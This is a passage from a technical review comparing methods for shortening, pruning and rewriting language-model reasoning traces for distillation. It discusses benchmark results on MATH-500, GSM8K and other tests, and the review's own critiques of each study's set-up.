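| SPIRIT | 91.4% (0.77) | 91.0% (0.76) | 84.8% (0.67) | 83.8% (0.81) |
| ConCISE | 92.9% (0.58) | 92.0% (0.58) | 84.9% (0.42) | 83.6% (0.56) |

ConCISE saved the most tokens in every column. The accuracy differences on MATH-500 are too small to rank the methods, since a one-point difference is only five problems. Both parts of ConCISE contributed to the saving. When Qiao and colleagues used them separately on the larger model, confidence injection gave a token ratio of 0.68 on MATH-500 and early stopping gave 0.69.

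The ConCISE training traces had about the same length and number of steps as those cut after one check. Qiao and colleagues attribute ConCISE's greater reduction in output length to the smaller number of checks in its traces. If they are right, the retained ratio is a poor predictor of that reduction, because a student copies the frequency of checks in its training traces more readily than their length.

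The evidence that ConCISE suppresses only needless checks is weaker. Even with the best phrases, the model still wrote a check more than 20% of the time, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that these checks were necessary. But they tested the phrases and the confidence measure $\hat{c}$ on 1,000 traces with correct final answers, so the tests cannot show whether the model would still write a check after a mistake, or whether $\hat{c}$ would stay low after a wrong answer.

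### When the deleted check had found an error

A check that finds an error changes what comes after it. Suppose a coat costs $80. A shop takes 25% off, then another 10% off the reduced price. Anna pays with a $100 note. How much change does she get? Here is an invented trace:

1. 25% of 80 is 20, so the price is now 80 − 20 = 60.
2. Another 10% is 8, so Anna pays 60 − 8 = 52.
3. Wait, the 10% is off the reduced price, so it is 6, and she pays 54.
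4. Her change is 100 − 54 = 46.

If a program deletes step 3, the trace has Anna paying 52 and then subtracting 54 from 100. The final answer is still right, so a filter that checks only the answer will accept the trace. During training, the student has to predict "54" in a context that contains "52", so fine-tuning pushes it to make the jump without a reason. At test time, the student might continue from its own wrong intermediate result, or it might have learned that a number need not match the one before it.

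The methods would treat this trace differently:

- Cutting after the first correct solution keeps step 3, because the correct answer comes only in step 4.
- Deleting all verification steps removes step 3 if the language model that labels the steps classifies it as a check. Its score would probably be high, since "54" is hard to predict without it, but the score doesn't matter when every check goes.
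- SPIRIT would probably keep step 3 or merge it for the same reason, although its averaging makes this uncertain.
- EPiC with $\tau = 0.5$ keeps steps 1 and 4, so the trace goes straight from a price of 60 to a payment of 54.
- ConCISE discards step 3 as soon as "wait" appears. If the model then continues without checking, it writes 100 − 52 = 48.

ConCISE's trace is consistent but wrong, so a filter on the final answer would remove it. This is an advantage over deletion, which can leave an incoherent trace with a correct answer that the filter would keep. But the filter would also remove the example from which the student could have learned to correct the mistake.

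### Disagreements about verification steps

The methods make different assumptions about which checks a student needs. Cutting after the first correct solution keeps the checks before it. Zhao and colleagues delete checks wherever they occur and find no loss of accuracy. ConCISE also reduces checks throughout the trace but leaves some. SPIRIT doesn't distinguish checks from other steps, and in Qiao and colleagues' analysis, its student kept more checks than students trained with the other methods.

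Researchers also disagree about what frequent checking means. Jia and colleagues count words such as "wait" as evidence of reasoning ability and are pleased that EPiC leaves their number unchanged, while Qiao and colleagues count similar words as signs of redundancy and try to reduce them. Both kinds of student kept their accuracy on MATH-500, so that benchmark can't show which interpretation is right. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already solves about nine in ten of its problems, which leaves few cases where an extra check could correct an answer. Harder benchmarks such as AIME are a better test, and the results on them are less uniform.

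Qiao and colleagues found that derivations were harder to remove than checks. On 340 MATH-500 problems with fairly short traces, the students that saved tokens did so mainly by writing fewer checks. The one method that noticeably reduced other steps, SPIRIT with preference training, also lost accuracy. This agrees with the collapse Zhao and colleagues saw when they deleted derivations.

A more careful experiment would delete only the checks that found no error and keep those that corrected one. That would avoid the problem in the example about Anna's change. But the training traces would then contain checks only after mistakes, and the student often cannot detect a mistake until it checks.

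## Rewriting traces with another model

In the trace about Anna's change, deleting the correction left an unexplained jump from 52 to 54. A compressor can avoid this by rewriting the solution from scratch: "25% off 80 leaves 60, 10% off that leaves 54, and 100 − 54 = 46." This version omits the wrong price and any reference to it. But the wording is now the compressor's, so the developer has to trust the compressor to keep every step the student needs.

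Most of these methods follow the same pipeline as *Compress-Distill*. The compressor model receives the question, the raw trace and instructions on what to keep, then writes a shorter trace for the student to train on. Some developers also use a program to check that the shorter trace reaches the right answer.

This check is weak. A raw trace normally ends with its answer, so the compressor can copy that answer even if the new steps don't lead to it.

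### Two versions of every solution

In *C3oT*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 shorten the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They told it to keep only the key information and add nothing, which roughly halved the length. They then trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat on both the original and the shortened solutions. They put a control phrase before each question to request either a detailed thought process or one "as brief as possible". At test time, the user always requests the brief one.

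The table shows the results on GSM8K. The reference for the token ratio is the student trained only on raw solutions.

| Training traces | 7B accuracy | 7B token ratio | 13B accuracy | 13B token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw only | 37.4% | 1 | 48.1% | 1 |
| Shortened only | 31.0% | 0.41 | 42.5% | 0.40 |
| Both, without control phrases | 34.5% | 0.64 | 44.5% | 0.59 |
| Both, with control phrases (C3oT) | 36.9% | 0.43 | 47.1% | 0.42 |
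| C3oT, length chosen per problem | 40.9% | 0.29 | 51.1% | 0.22 |

Training on shortened solutions alone lowered accuracy by about six points. Adding the raw solutions recovered most of the loss, and the outputs stayed almost as short. Some of the recovery may come from extra training, since using both versions doubles the number of examples. But the control phrases helped, since students trained on the same examples without them were less accurate and produced longer outputs.

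In the last row, Kang and colleagues chose the length by experiment. They had GPT-4 write versions of each solution with between 50% and 100% of the text removed. Starting with the shortest versions, they trained models on four fifths of the problems and tested them on the remaining fifth, with three random seeds. If at least one of the three attempts at a problem succeeded, they added that version to the training set. Otherwise, they tried the next longer version. This required up to 15 training runs for each of six lengths, but it produced the best students in the table. It also measures what a student can do with a given amount of reasoning, which a compressor can only predict.

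Replacing GPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat-7B, a weaker compressor, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy only slightly, from 36.9% to 36.1%, but raised its token ratio from 0.43 to 0.59. Leaving out unnecessary information is apparently harder than keeping what a short solution needs.

### Rewriting long traces in chunks

C3oT's prompt works much worse on long traces. *R1-Compress* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) used it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to shorten 3,620 of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, and only 442 of the shortened traces kept the original answer. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" fell from 18.7 to 0.15 per trace.

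A 14-billion-parameter student trained on such traces solved 65.8% of MATH-500, down from 79.8% before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of reflection. They may be right, but if they trained only on the traces that kept their answers, this student also had about a sixth as many examples as the one trained with their own method, which could explain part of the drop.

Their method, R1-Compress, gives the compressor a smaller job. A program splits each trace at blank lines into chunks of at least about 50 words. The compressor sees one chunk at a time and writes eight shorter candidates for it, with instructions to simplify the wording but keep every check and even the mistakes. The program discards the longest candidates. From the remaining set $\tilde{\mathcal{C}}_i$ for chunk $i$, it selects

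$$\hat{c}_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\hat{c}\,\in\,\tilde{\mathcal{C}}_i}\; p\left(\hat{c} \mid x,\, \hat{c}_1^{*}, \dots, \hat{c}_{i-1}^{*}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question and $\hat{c}_1^{*}, \dots, \hat{c}_{i-1}^{*}$ are the chunks already selected. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, supplies the probabilities. The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to change an earlier choice.

The rule is meant to make neighbouring chunks fit together, but it also favours short candidates. The log-probability of a chunk is a sum over its tokens, and every token lowers it. A 40-token candidate that averages −0.5 per token scores −20. A 60-token candidate that averages −0.4 scores −24 and is rejected, although its tokens are easier to predict on average.

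Wang and colleagues began with 5,000 traces and excluded those with more than 30 chunks, which left about 3,800. They then filtered by checks on the answer and the retained ratio, which reduced the set to 2,513. The chunk limit removes the longest traces, which probably belong to the hardest problems.

The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with average output tokens in brackets. "Random candidates" means R1-Compress without the search.

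| Training traces | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Raw | 88.0% (3,781) | 93.0% (3,147) |
| TokenSkip | 82.8% (4,236) | 89.8% (3,004) |
| Random candidates | 81.2% (3,880) | 89.8% (2,899) |
| R1-Compress | 84.8% (3,369) | 92.4% (2,661) |

The search made the students more accurate and their outputs shorter, but compared with raw traces, R1-Compress saved only 11% of tokens with the smaller student and 15% with the larger one. Wang and colleagues report a saving of about 20%, but this counts only the larger student's correct answers. The instruction to keep every check probably explains the small savings. The rewritten traces kept 78% of the words that signal reflection, and Qiao and colleagues had found that students save tokens mainly by checking less.

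### Choosing how much to cut

*Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sets the length of each rewritten trace by the problem's difficulty, whereas R1-Compress gives the same instructions for every problem. DeepSeek-R1 both generates the original traces and shortens them. Given the question and its raw trace, it classifies the problem as easy, medium or hard and rewrites the trace using a template for that level, with more detailed reasoning for harder problems. The rewritten traces average 720 tokens, about a tenth of the 6,801-token average in OpenThoughts, the collection that supplied the problems.

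Wu and colleagues trained six students on 25,000 problems, once with raw traces and once with rewritten ones. All six were more accurate on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the rewritten traces than with the raw ones. But both kinds of training seem to have harmed at least two of the students. The table includes their accuracy before fine-tuning, which Xia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured.

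| Student and benchmark | Untuned | Raw traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, GSM8K | 93.1% | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 79.8% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 86.2% | 26.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 48.6% | 32.2% | 34.2% |

Different test set-ups can shift scores by a few points, but not normally by 15 or 60. One possible cause of such large gaps is a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which Wu and colleagues used for their main models. If these students had the same window, many raw traces would not have fitted into it. The comparison would then show that rewritten traces do less damage when the window is short, which is a weaker finding than that they teach better.

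Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Long to Lean*, choose the length by shortening repeatedly. In their method, MACC, the student writes a raw trace $r_0$, and GPT-4o-mini shortens it, then shortens the result, and so on:

$$r_i = C(x, r_{i-1}), \qquad r^{*} = r_{i-1}\ \text{ at the first } i \text{ with } |r_i| > |r_{i-1}|$$

Here $C$ is the compressor and $r^{*}$ is the trace used for training. If no round makes the trace longer, the process ends after a fixed number of rounds. The rule relies on token elasticity, the observation that a model often writes more when its prompt allows too few tokens than when the limit is looser. Yan and colleagues treat an increase in length as a sign that further cuts would remove something important. But their algorithm never checks the answer, so a trace could lose an essential step in the second round and continue to shrink.

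The student trains on the final versions, marked with a special token, and on some raw traces without the token. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after training and, in brackets, the token ratio relative to the untuned model.

| Student | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.2% → 81.1% (0.42) | 48.6% → 44.0% (0.39) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.4% → 86.2% (0.50) | 71.4% → 58.4% (0.44) |
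| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 83.7% → 80.5% (0.69) | 61.6% → 54.0% (0.46) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.9% → 90.1% (0.53) | 90.2% → 86.8% (0.55) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.0% → 79.3% (0.48) | 80.6% → 76.0% (0.40) |

Yan and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 5.6% over other compression methods. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, MACC scored 58.4% on MATH-500 using 255 tokens, and TokenSkip scored 52.8% using 331. Both scores are far below the untuned model's 71.4%. The two reasoning models lost no accuracy on GSM8K, perhaps because their long traces contained more unnecessary text. They lost several points on MATH-500, which was outside the range of their training problems.

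Yan and colleagues found that traces shortened by GPT-4o-mini suited some mid-sized students better than those shortened by the stronger GPT-4o. They suggest that a strong compressor may drop steps that are unnecessary for it but necessary for a smaller student.

### Training the compressor

A developer can also train the compressor for its job. Nobody has a collection of ideally shortened traces for it to imitate, so Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, used reinforcement learning. The compressor starts as a copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that wrote the raw traces. It writes eight shortened versions $\hat{r}$ of each trace, and a frozen reasoning model scores them:

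$$S_{\text{ans}} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|} \log p\left(a_j \mid x, \hat{r}, a_{<j}\right), \qquad S_{\text{think}} = \frac{1}{|\hat{r}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{r}|} \log p\left(\hat{r}_j \mid x, \hat{r}_{<j}\right)$$

$$R = S_{\text{ans}} + \beta\, S_{\text{think}}$$

$S_{\text{ans}}$ is high if the frozen model assigns high probability to the correct answer $a$ after reading the shortened trace. $S_{\text{think}}$ is high if the trace looks like something that model would write. Training makes the compressor more likely to produce versions that score above the average of their group of eight. The trained compressor then shortens a separate set of about 9,000 traces, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B adds a final answer to each.

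$S_{\text{ans}}$ alone would be easy to exploit. For the problem about Leo's age, the trace "Leo is 42" makes the answer almost certain but contains no reasoning. $S_{\text{think}}$ discourages such traces because a reasoning model rarely starts that way.

The two scores need separate averages because the trace is much longer than the answer. Suppose the answer has 50 tokens and the trace has 2,000. Raising the log-probability of every answer token by 1 raises $R$ by 1, but raises a joint average over all 2,050 tokens by only 0.02. When Hu and colleagues used the joint average as the reward, the student's outputs were 5% longer than after training on raw traces.

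Neither score rewards brevity directly. The compressor shortens traces because its prompt specifies a relatively concise summary that keeps the reflection and exploration. Hu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for the share of text removed. This barely shortened outputs, and average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 53.5% to 52.0% with a small weight on the reward and 50.9% with a larger one.

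The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with average output tokens in brackets. "Prompt only" uses the same compressor before reinforcement learning.

| Training traces | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 64.8% (593) | 75.8% (615) | 79.6% (580) |
| Raw | 69.6% (4,255) | 84.8% (5,247) | 88.8% (3,877) |
| Prompt only | 55.8% (1,057) | 68.6% (1,034) | 75.2% (1,006) |
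| ConMax | 67.4% (3,357) | 81.8% (3,691) | 87.2% (3,045) |

On MATH-500, ConMax reduced token use by 21% to 30% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3 points. Hu and colleagues emphasise a larger reduction of 43% with a loss of 0.7 points, which is the 7-billion-parameter student's average over the five benchmarks. That result is probably a little optimistic, because they chose $\beta = 1.2$ after comparing six values on the same benchmarks, and average accuracy varied between 51.4% and 53.5% without a clear pattern.

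Students fine-tuned on the prompted compressor's traces performed worse than they had before fine-tuning. They also wrote less than a third as much as ConMax's students, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning picks better text to keep at a given length. ConMax's compressor may have learned, in part, to cut less.

### Mixing raw and rewritten traces

C3oT and MACC both include raw traces in the training data, because a student trained only on short traces may lose the ability to reason at length when a problem requires it. Raw traces preserve that ability, and control phrases let the student distinguish the long and short styles. TokenSkip leaves about one trace in six complete for a similar reason, and Liu and colleagues kept complete solutions when they taught models to skip steps.

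C3oT's results suggest that learning to reason at length also makes a model's short answers more accurate. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) test this on long traces in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces while keeping their structure, including checks and alternative attempts, and obtained 984 usable versions. Based on the average lengths they report, the rewritten examples were about a sixth as long as the originals.

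They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the mixture, with instructions to think either in detail or briefly. At test time they also tried an instruction, absent from the training data, to think at a level of detail between the two. To make the comparison fair, they shortened the training so that the model saw as many examples in total as one trained on raw traces. The lengths in the table are apparently in characters.

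| Training traces | Instruction at test time | MATH-500 accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw only | – | 92.4% | 12,351 |
| Rewritten only | – | 82.6% | 3,206 |
| Both | Brief | 81.0% | 2,964 |
| Both | Detailed | 92.6% | 1,162 |
| Both | In between | 94.6% | 8,649 |

(The length for the detailed instruction is probably a misprint, since that instruction led to the longest outputs on the other two benchmarks.)

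With the brief instruction, the mixed student did no better than the student trained only on rewritten traces, so the benefit that C3oT found did not appear here. In C3oT, GPT-4 only halved solutions that were already short, whereas here the compressor removed most of a long trace. A student may be unable to do without that much text, whatever else it learns.

The in-between instruction was more useful because it reduced length on MATH-500 by 30% with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points, or 11 problems, but results varied by about two points between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. In effect, the mixture let the user choose a length between the two extremes.

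Mixing did not make up for poor rewriting. Yu and colleagues replaced their compressor's instructions with ones close to C3oT's, asking for the shortest version with only the key information. With these instructions, the accuracy of the student trained on mixed data fell from 94.6% to 85.4%.

### When the compressor knows the answer

Here is another short trace for the problem about Leo's age: "Leo is 42, because half of 42 is 21, and Marcus is 26 − 5 = 21." Every statement is true, but the trace justifies 42 without deriving it. A student model that imitates this style has to give the answer before the reasoning, which only works if it can get the answer without intermediate steps.

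*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on traces written with access to the answer harms a student model. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same 935 mathematics problems with two kinds of prompt. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt also contained the correct answer, and the model had to write reasoning that led to it, much as STaR's model does for problems it has failed. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained Qwen3-8B separately on each set.

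Averaged over three training runs, the answer-blind student's accuracy on MATH-500 was 95.1%, almost the same as the untuned model's 95.2%. The answer-conditioned student's accuracy was 78.9%, 16.2 points lower than the answer-blind student's. On GSM8K, the answer-blind student scored 95.4% and the answer-conditioned student 90.5%. The gap between the two students on MATH-500 was zero at the easiest level and about 20 points at the two hardest.

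The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters compared with 24,700. To test whether length mattered, Lee and colleagues truncated the answer-blind traces to match, keeping the correct answer, and trained a third student on them, which scored 95.0%. Removing about a quarter of an answer-blind trace therefore did no measurable harm, while training on traces that were shorter because the model knew the answer did a lot of harm.

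At test time, the answer-conditioned student wrote about 29% more than the answer-blind one, even though it was trained on shorter traces. It also failed to give an answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any search in its training data. In their account, the student had not learned how to look for an unknown answer, so it kept writing without reaching one.

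The main symptom in the training traces is that the answer comes too early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47% of answer-conditioned traces, compared with 27% of answer-blind traces. Lee and colleagues trained one student on the 438 answer-conditioned traces with early answers and another on the remaining 497. The first scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. They then deleted the line where the answer first appears from each of the 438 traces and trained again. Removing that line, about 1.4% of a typical trace, raised accuracy to 88.8%.

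The instruction mattered more than the visible answer. When the model saw the answer but had to derive it before stating it, the student scored 90.7%. By the published figures, that recovers 73% of the loss, although Lee and colleagues put it at about two thirds. Students scored 93.7% and 94.3% under two more neutral instructions, with the answer still visible.

Across eight reasoning models, each trained on its own traces, the loss ranged from 1.2 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 29.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. The loss was larger for models that moved the answer further toward the start of the trace when they could see it.

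These experiments used traces written from scratch, so applying their results to rewritten traces is an inference. A compressor can follow the order of a real derivation, but it nearly always has the answer too. Kang and colleagues include the answer in the prompt, and for most other compressors it appears at the end of the raw trace. R1-Compress is a partial exception because its compressor receives one chunk at a time and may not reach the answer until late in the trace.

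One training example in C3oT shows that shortening can remove a derivation. The raw solution adds 48 and 24 to find that Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May. The shortened version ends with "She sold 72 clips in April and May", without showing the addition.

The most direct evidence comes from another comparison by Yu and colleagues. They put the answer in the prompt, had a model generate new reasoning, and used that reasoning as the short half of the mixture. The student scored 91.0% on MATH-500, compared with 94.6% after structure-preserving rewriting, and its outputs were about 50% longer. Lee and colleagues also found lower accuracy with longer outputs. But the two kinds of short trace also differ in how closely they follow the original, and the compressor told to keep only the key information led to an even lower score, although it was not given the answer separately.

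Instructions to keep the original steps in order resemble the neutral prompts, which lowered the scores of Lee and colleagues' student models by only about a point. An instruction to keep only what is needed to solve the problem gives the compressor more freedom to start from the answer. A developer can check for this before training by comparing how early the answer appears in the raw and rewritten traces.

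## Controlled comparisons of raw, shortened and missing traces

The experiments so far do not show which family of methods works best, because few papers share a set-up. Without fine-tuning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 93.1% of GSM8K in Qiao and colleagues' tests and 87.9% in Yan and colleagues'. That gap reflects only how the researchers ran the test, yet it is larger than many of the effects they were measuring. Output limits ranged from 512 tokens in Xia and colleagues' GSM8K tests to 32,768 in Yuan and colleagues' tests of long traces, and a low limit penalises wordy models. Retained ratios also varied, from below 0.1 to above 0.9.

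Baselines also differ. Yan and colleagues report an average saving of 47 tokens, which is about a fifth of a typical GSM8K trace but 1% or less of many long traces. Researchers usually rerun competing methods under their own settings, which may not suit those methods. For example, *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025) introduces UCoT and reports that TokenSkip and truncation both lose accuracy in the same tests.

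*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) recommends reporting the absolute change from a matched baseline in the same model family. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) offers a common platform for testing different kinds of methods on several models and four datasets. Two fine-tuning studies from June 2026 go further, each keeping the student models and tests fixed while changing the training text.

### Raw, rewritten, truncated and missing traces

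Griot and colleagues collected 283,335 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 281,911 from gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model whose traces were about half as long. Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B each rewrote all the traces in shorter form. On average, they kept 14% and 9% of the characters in a Qwen trace, respectively, and 21% and 15% of those in a gpt-oss trace.

Griot and colleagues trained four students, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. They used full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, on all four, and ran LoRA separately on the first three. With two teachers, that makes 14 combinations of student, training method and teacher. They ran each combination on raw traces and on both rewritten versions, and did six more runs on answers with no trace, for a total of 48 runs.

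Seven further runs used truncated traces, which Griot and colleagues made by cutting off each raw Qwen trace at the token length of its Ministral version and attaching the correct answer. The table gives accuracy over all test questions for the Qwen teacher.

| Student and training | Raw | Llama-70B rewrite | Ministral rewrite | Truncated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 47.9% | 39.0% |
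| Qwen3.5-0.8B, full | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 41.7% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 59.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, full | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 76.9% | – |

Students trained on raw traces scored highest in every row and in all seven combinations with the gpt-oss teacher. They beat students trained on the better rewritten version by 2.2 to 5.0 points with the Qwen teacher and by 3.6 to 8.3 with the gpt-oss teacher. The lead was larger with gpt-oss because most students trained on raw traces did better with that teacher, while those trained on rewritten traces scored about the same with either. The raw-trace students perhaps did better because the shorter gpt-oss traces were easier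 to imitate.

This result may not extend to other kinds of questions, because nine in ten training traces came from two multiple-choice collections, one medical and one mathematical, and the tests contain no competition problems.

The students also received unequal amounts of training. Each trained on every example once, but shorter examples fill fewer batches. Based on the published settings, the 9-billion-parameter model received roughly three times as many updates on raw traces as on Llama-70B's rewrites. More passes over the rewritten traces might have narrowed the gap.

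Griot and colleagues also checked whether the compressors had corrupted the reasoning. They used gpt-oss-120B to compare every rewritten Qwen trace with its original, and it rated 98% of them faithful. On GSM8K, it rated nearly all the rewritten traces faithful but only about 86% as supporting the correct answer. A language model's ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that outright corruption is not the main cause of the loss.

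### What the truncation control rules out

If rewritten traces have different effects from raw ones only because they contain fewer tokens, truncated traces of the same length should work equally well. Truncation did worse than Ministral's rewrites for the two weaker students and slightly better for the two stronger ones. Llama-70B's rewrites matched or beat truncation for the stronger students, but they were also more than a third longer.

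Overall accuracy therefore rules out the token-count explanation only for the weaker students. The results by subject are much clearer. This table shows them for Qwen3.5-9B trained with LoRA, the configuration with the best answer-only student.

| Training text | Mathematics | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 94.3% | 75.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-70B rewrite | 90.4% | 71.5% | 92.8% |
| Ministral rewrite | 88.9% | 69.5% | 93.2% |
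| Truncated | 61.2% | 71.8% | 93.8% |
| Answer only | 31.9% | 65.3% | 91.1% |

In mathematics, Ministral's rewrites beat truncated traces of the same length by 28 points, and they also won by a wide margin for every other student. Truncated traces may do worse because they usually stop long before the solution, so the student learns to state an answer that its reasoning has not reached. On GSM8K, the teacher's outputs averaged 1,689 tokens and were cut to match Ministral's rewrites, which averaged 117.

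Science questions can't distinguish the methods, because the student scored 91.1% with no trace. Medicine leaves more room for differences. It also counts for more in the overall score than mathematics, with at least 5,581 test questions compared with 1,753, so truncation can look competitive overall while failing at mathematics.

In mathematics, training on raw traces raised accuracy by 62 points over the answer-only student. Ministral's rewrites achieved 91% of that gain with 12% of the training tokens, while truncation achieved 47%. In medicine, the gain from raw traces was much smaller, and the rewrites achieved only 41% of it, compared with 64% for truncation. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces are dense with facts, such as drug names and doses, which a compressor cannot drop without loss.

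The scores from answer-only training under full fine-tuning mostly reflect failed training runs, so they are not a usable lower baseline. Both Qwen students kept writing until the output limit on nearly every question, and the Llama student stopped after two tokens.

The truncation runs are also flawed for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, because Griot and colleagues used eight GPUs to train on truncated traces and four to train on Ministral's rewrites. The settings per GPU were the same, so the students made about half as many updates on truncated traces. But the GPU counts match for the other two students, and their gap in mathematics is even wider. With LoRA, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 49.1% after training on Ministral's rewrites and 12.3% after training on truncated traces. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures are 87.8% and 45.3%.

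The control kept the beginning of each trace, which was probably not an unusually weak way to truncate. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares keeping different parts of traces that exceed a length limit, and reports results that slightly favor the beginning across three models.

Training loss did not predict these results. With the Qwen teacher, training on truncated traces always ended with a lower loss than training on Ministral's rewrites, but usually produced less accurate students. With the gpt-oss teacher, most larger students reached a lower loss on rewritten traces than on raw ones, but raw traces still produced better students.

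### How the output limit affects students of raw traces

Griot and colleagues limited every output to 8,192 tokens. Models trained on raw traces reached this limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions, while most models trained on rewritten traces reached it on 1% or fewer. An output that stops before its final answer normally counts as wrong, so the limit puts raw traces at a disadvantage, and their overall lead may be an underestimate.

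For one student, the limit was enough to reverse the result in mathematics. The last column below covers all subjects.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw | Llama-70B rewrite | Ministral rewrite | Raw outputs hitting the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher, LoRA | 45.8% | 58.1% | 54.6% | 15.4% |
| Qwen teacher, full | 67.1% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 6.1% |
| gpt-oss teacher, LoRA | 69.0% | 63.2% | 55.4% | 4.4% |
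| gpt-oss teacher, full | 81.2% | 70.9% | 67.1% | 1.8% |

With the shorter gpt-oss traces, fewer outputs reached the limit and models trained on raw traces scored clearly higher. The first two rows, which favor rewriting, are therefore not enough to conclude that rewriting teaches mathematics better.

A higher limit might not have allowed every unfinished answer to finish, since some may have been loops. Training on short traces also doesn't guarantee that a student learns to stop. The smallest student, fully fine-tuned on Llama-70B's rewrites of Qwen traces, hit the limit on 23.1% of questions, even though its typical output was short.

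Plotting accuracy at every token limit shows more than reporting it at a single limit. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for Qwen3-4B. On one set of problems, a student trained to write less had solved about 80% by 4,000 tokens, while its teacher had solved fewer than half. Accuracy at that limit alone can't distinguish better reasoning from finishing sooner.

### What rewriting saves

With the Qwen teacher, rewriting cut the Qwen students' training text from 635 million tokens to 102 million when Llama-70B was the rewriter and 74 million when Ministral was. Across all combinations, the rewritten sets had 12% to 30% as many tokens as the raw sets, and training on them took between about an eighth and half as long.

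Training times understate the training compute saved by using shortened traces for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter students, because the runs on raw traces used twice as many GPUs. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B took 3.3 hours (26.7 GPU-hours) on raw traces and 1.0 hour (4.1 GPU-hours) on Llama-70B's rewrites.

Llama-70B took 66.5 GPU-hours to rewrite the Qwen traces, so a developer would have to train about three such students before the GPU-hours saved in training made up for it. Ministral took 9.2 GPU-hours, which training one student would make up for.

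The saving at test time recurs with each question the student answers. After full fine-tuning on raw Qwen traces, the 9-billion-parameter student averaged 1,814 tokens per question. After training on Llama-70B's rewrites, it averaged 223, an inference token ratio of 0.12, and its accuracy was 3.2 points lower. Across all combinations, rewriting made the median reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter.

### Which score to use, and how much to remove

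Lyu and colleagues used far less data but varied the shortening more systematically. They trained students on 5,000 short traces from the Natural Reasoning collection, or on LIMO, a smaller set of long traces. The main student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They pruned both tokens and steps with three scores: LLMLingua-2, entropy and self-information.

The token and step columns in the paper's main results table appear to be swapped, since two appendix experiments repeat its figures under the opposite labels. The version below corrects this and gives average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 after training on shortened traces. The student trained on raw traces scored 67.1%.

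| Unit and score | Target ratio 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, LLMLingua-2 | 64.6% | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| Tokens, entropy | 64.6% | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| Tokens, self-information | 63.2% | 42.2% | 33.3% |
| Tokens, self-information with symbols protected | 67.5% | 63.2% | 60.8% |
| Steps, LLMLingua-2 | 65.2% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Steps, entropy | 63.7% | 58.3% | 46.5% |
| Steps, self-information | 64.0% | 58.5% | 45.0% |

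The choice of score matters a lot when deleting tokens. With a target of deleting 30% of the text, scoring by entropy or by self-information removed 30% of the mathematical symbols, about as many as random deletion would. LLMLingua-2 removed 15% of the symbols and more of the common function words than either of the others.

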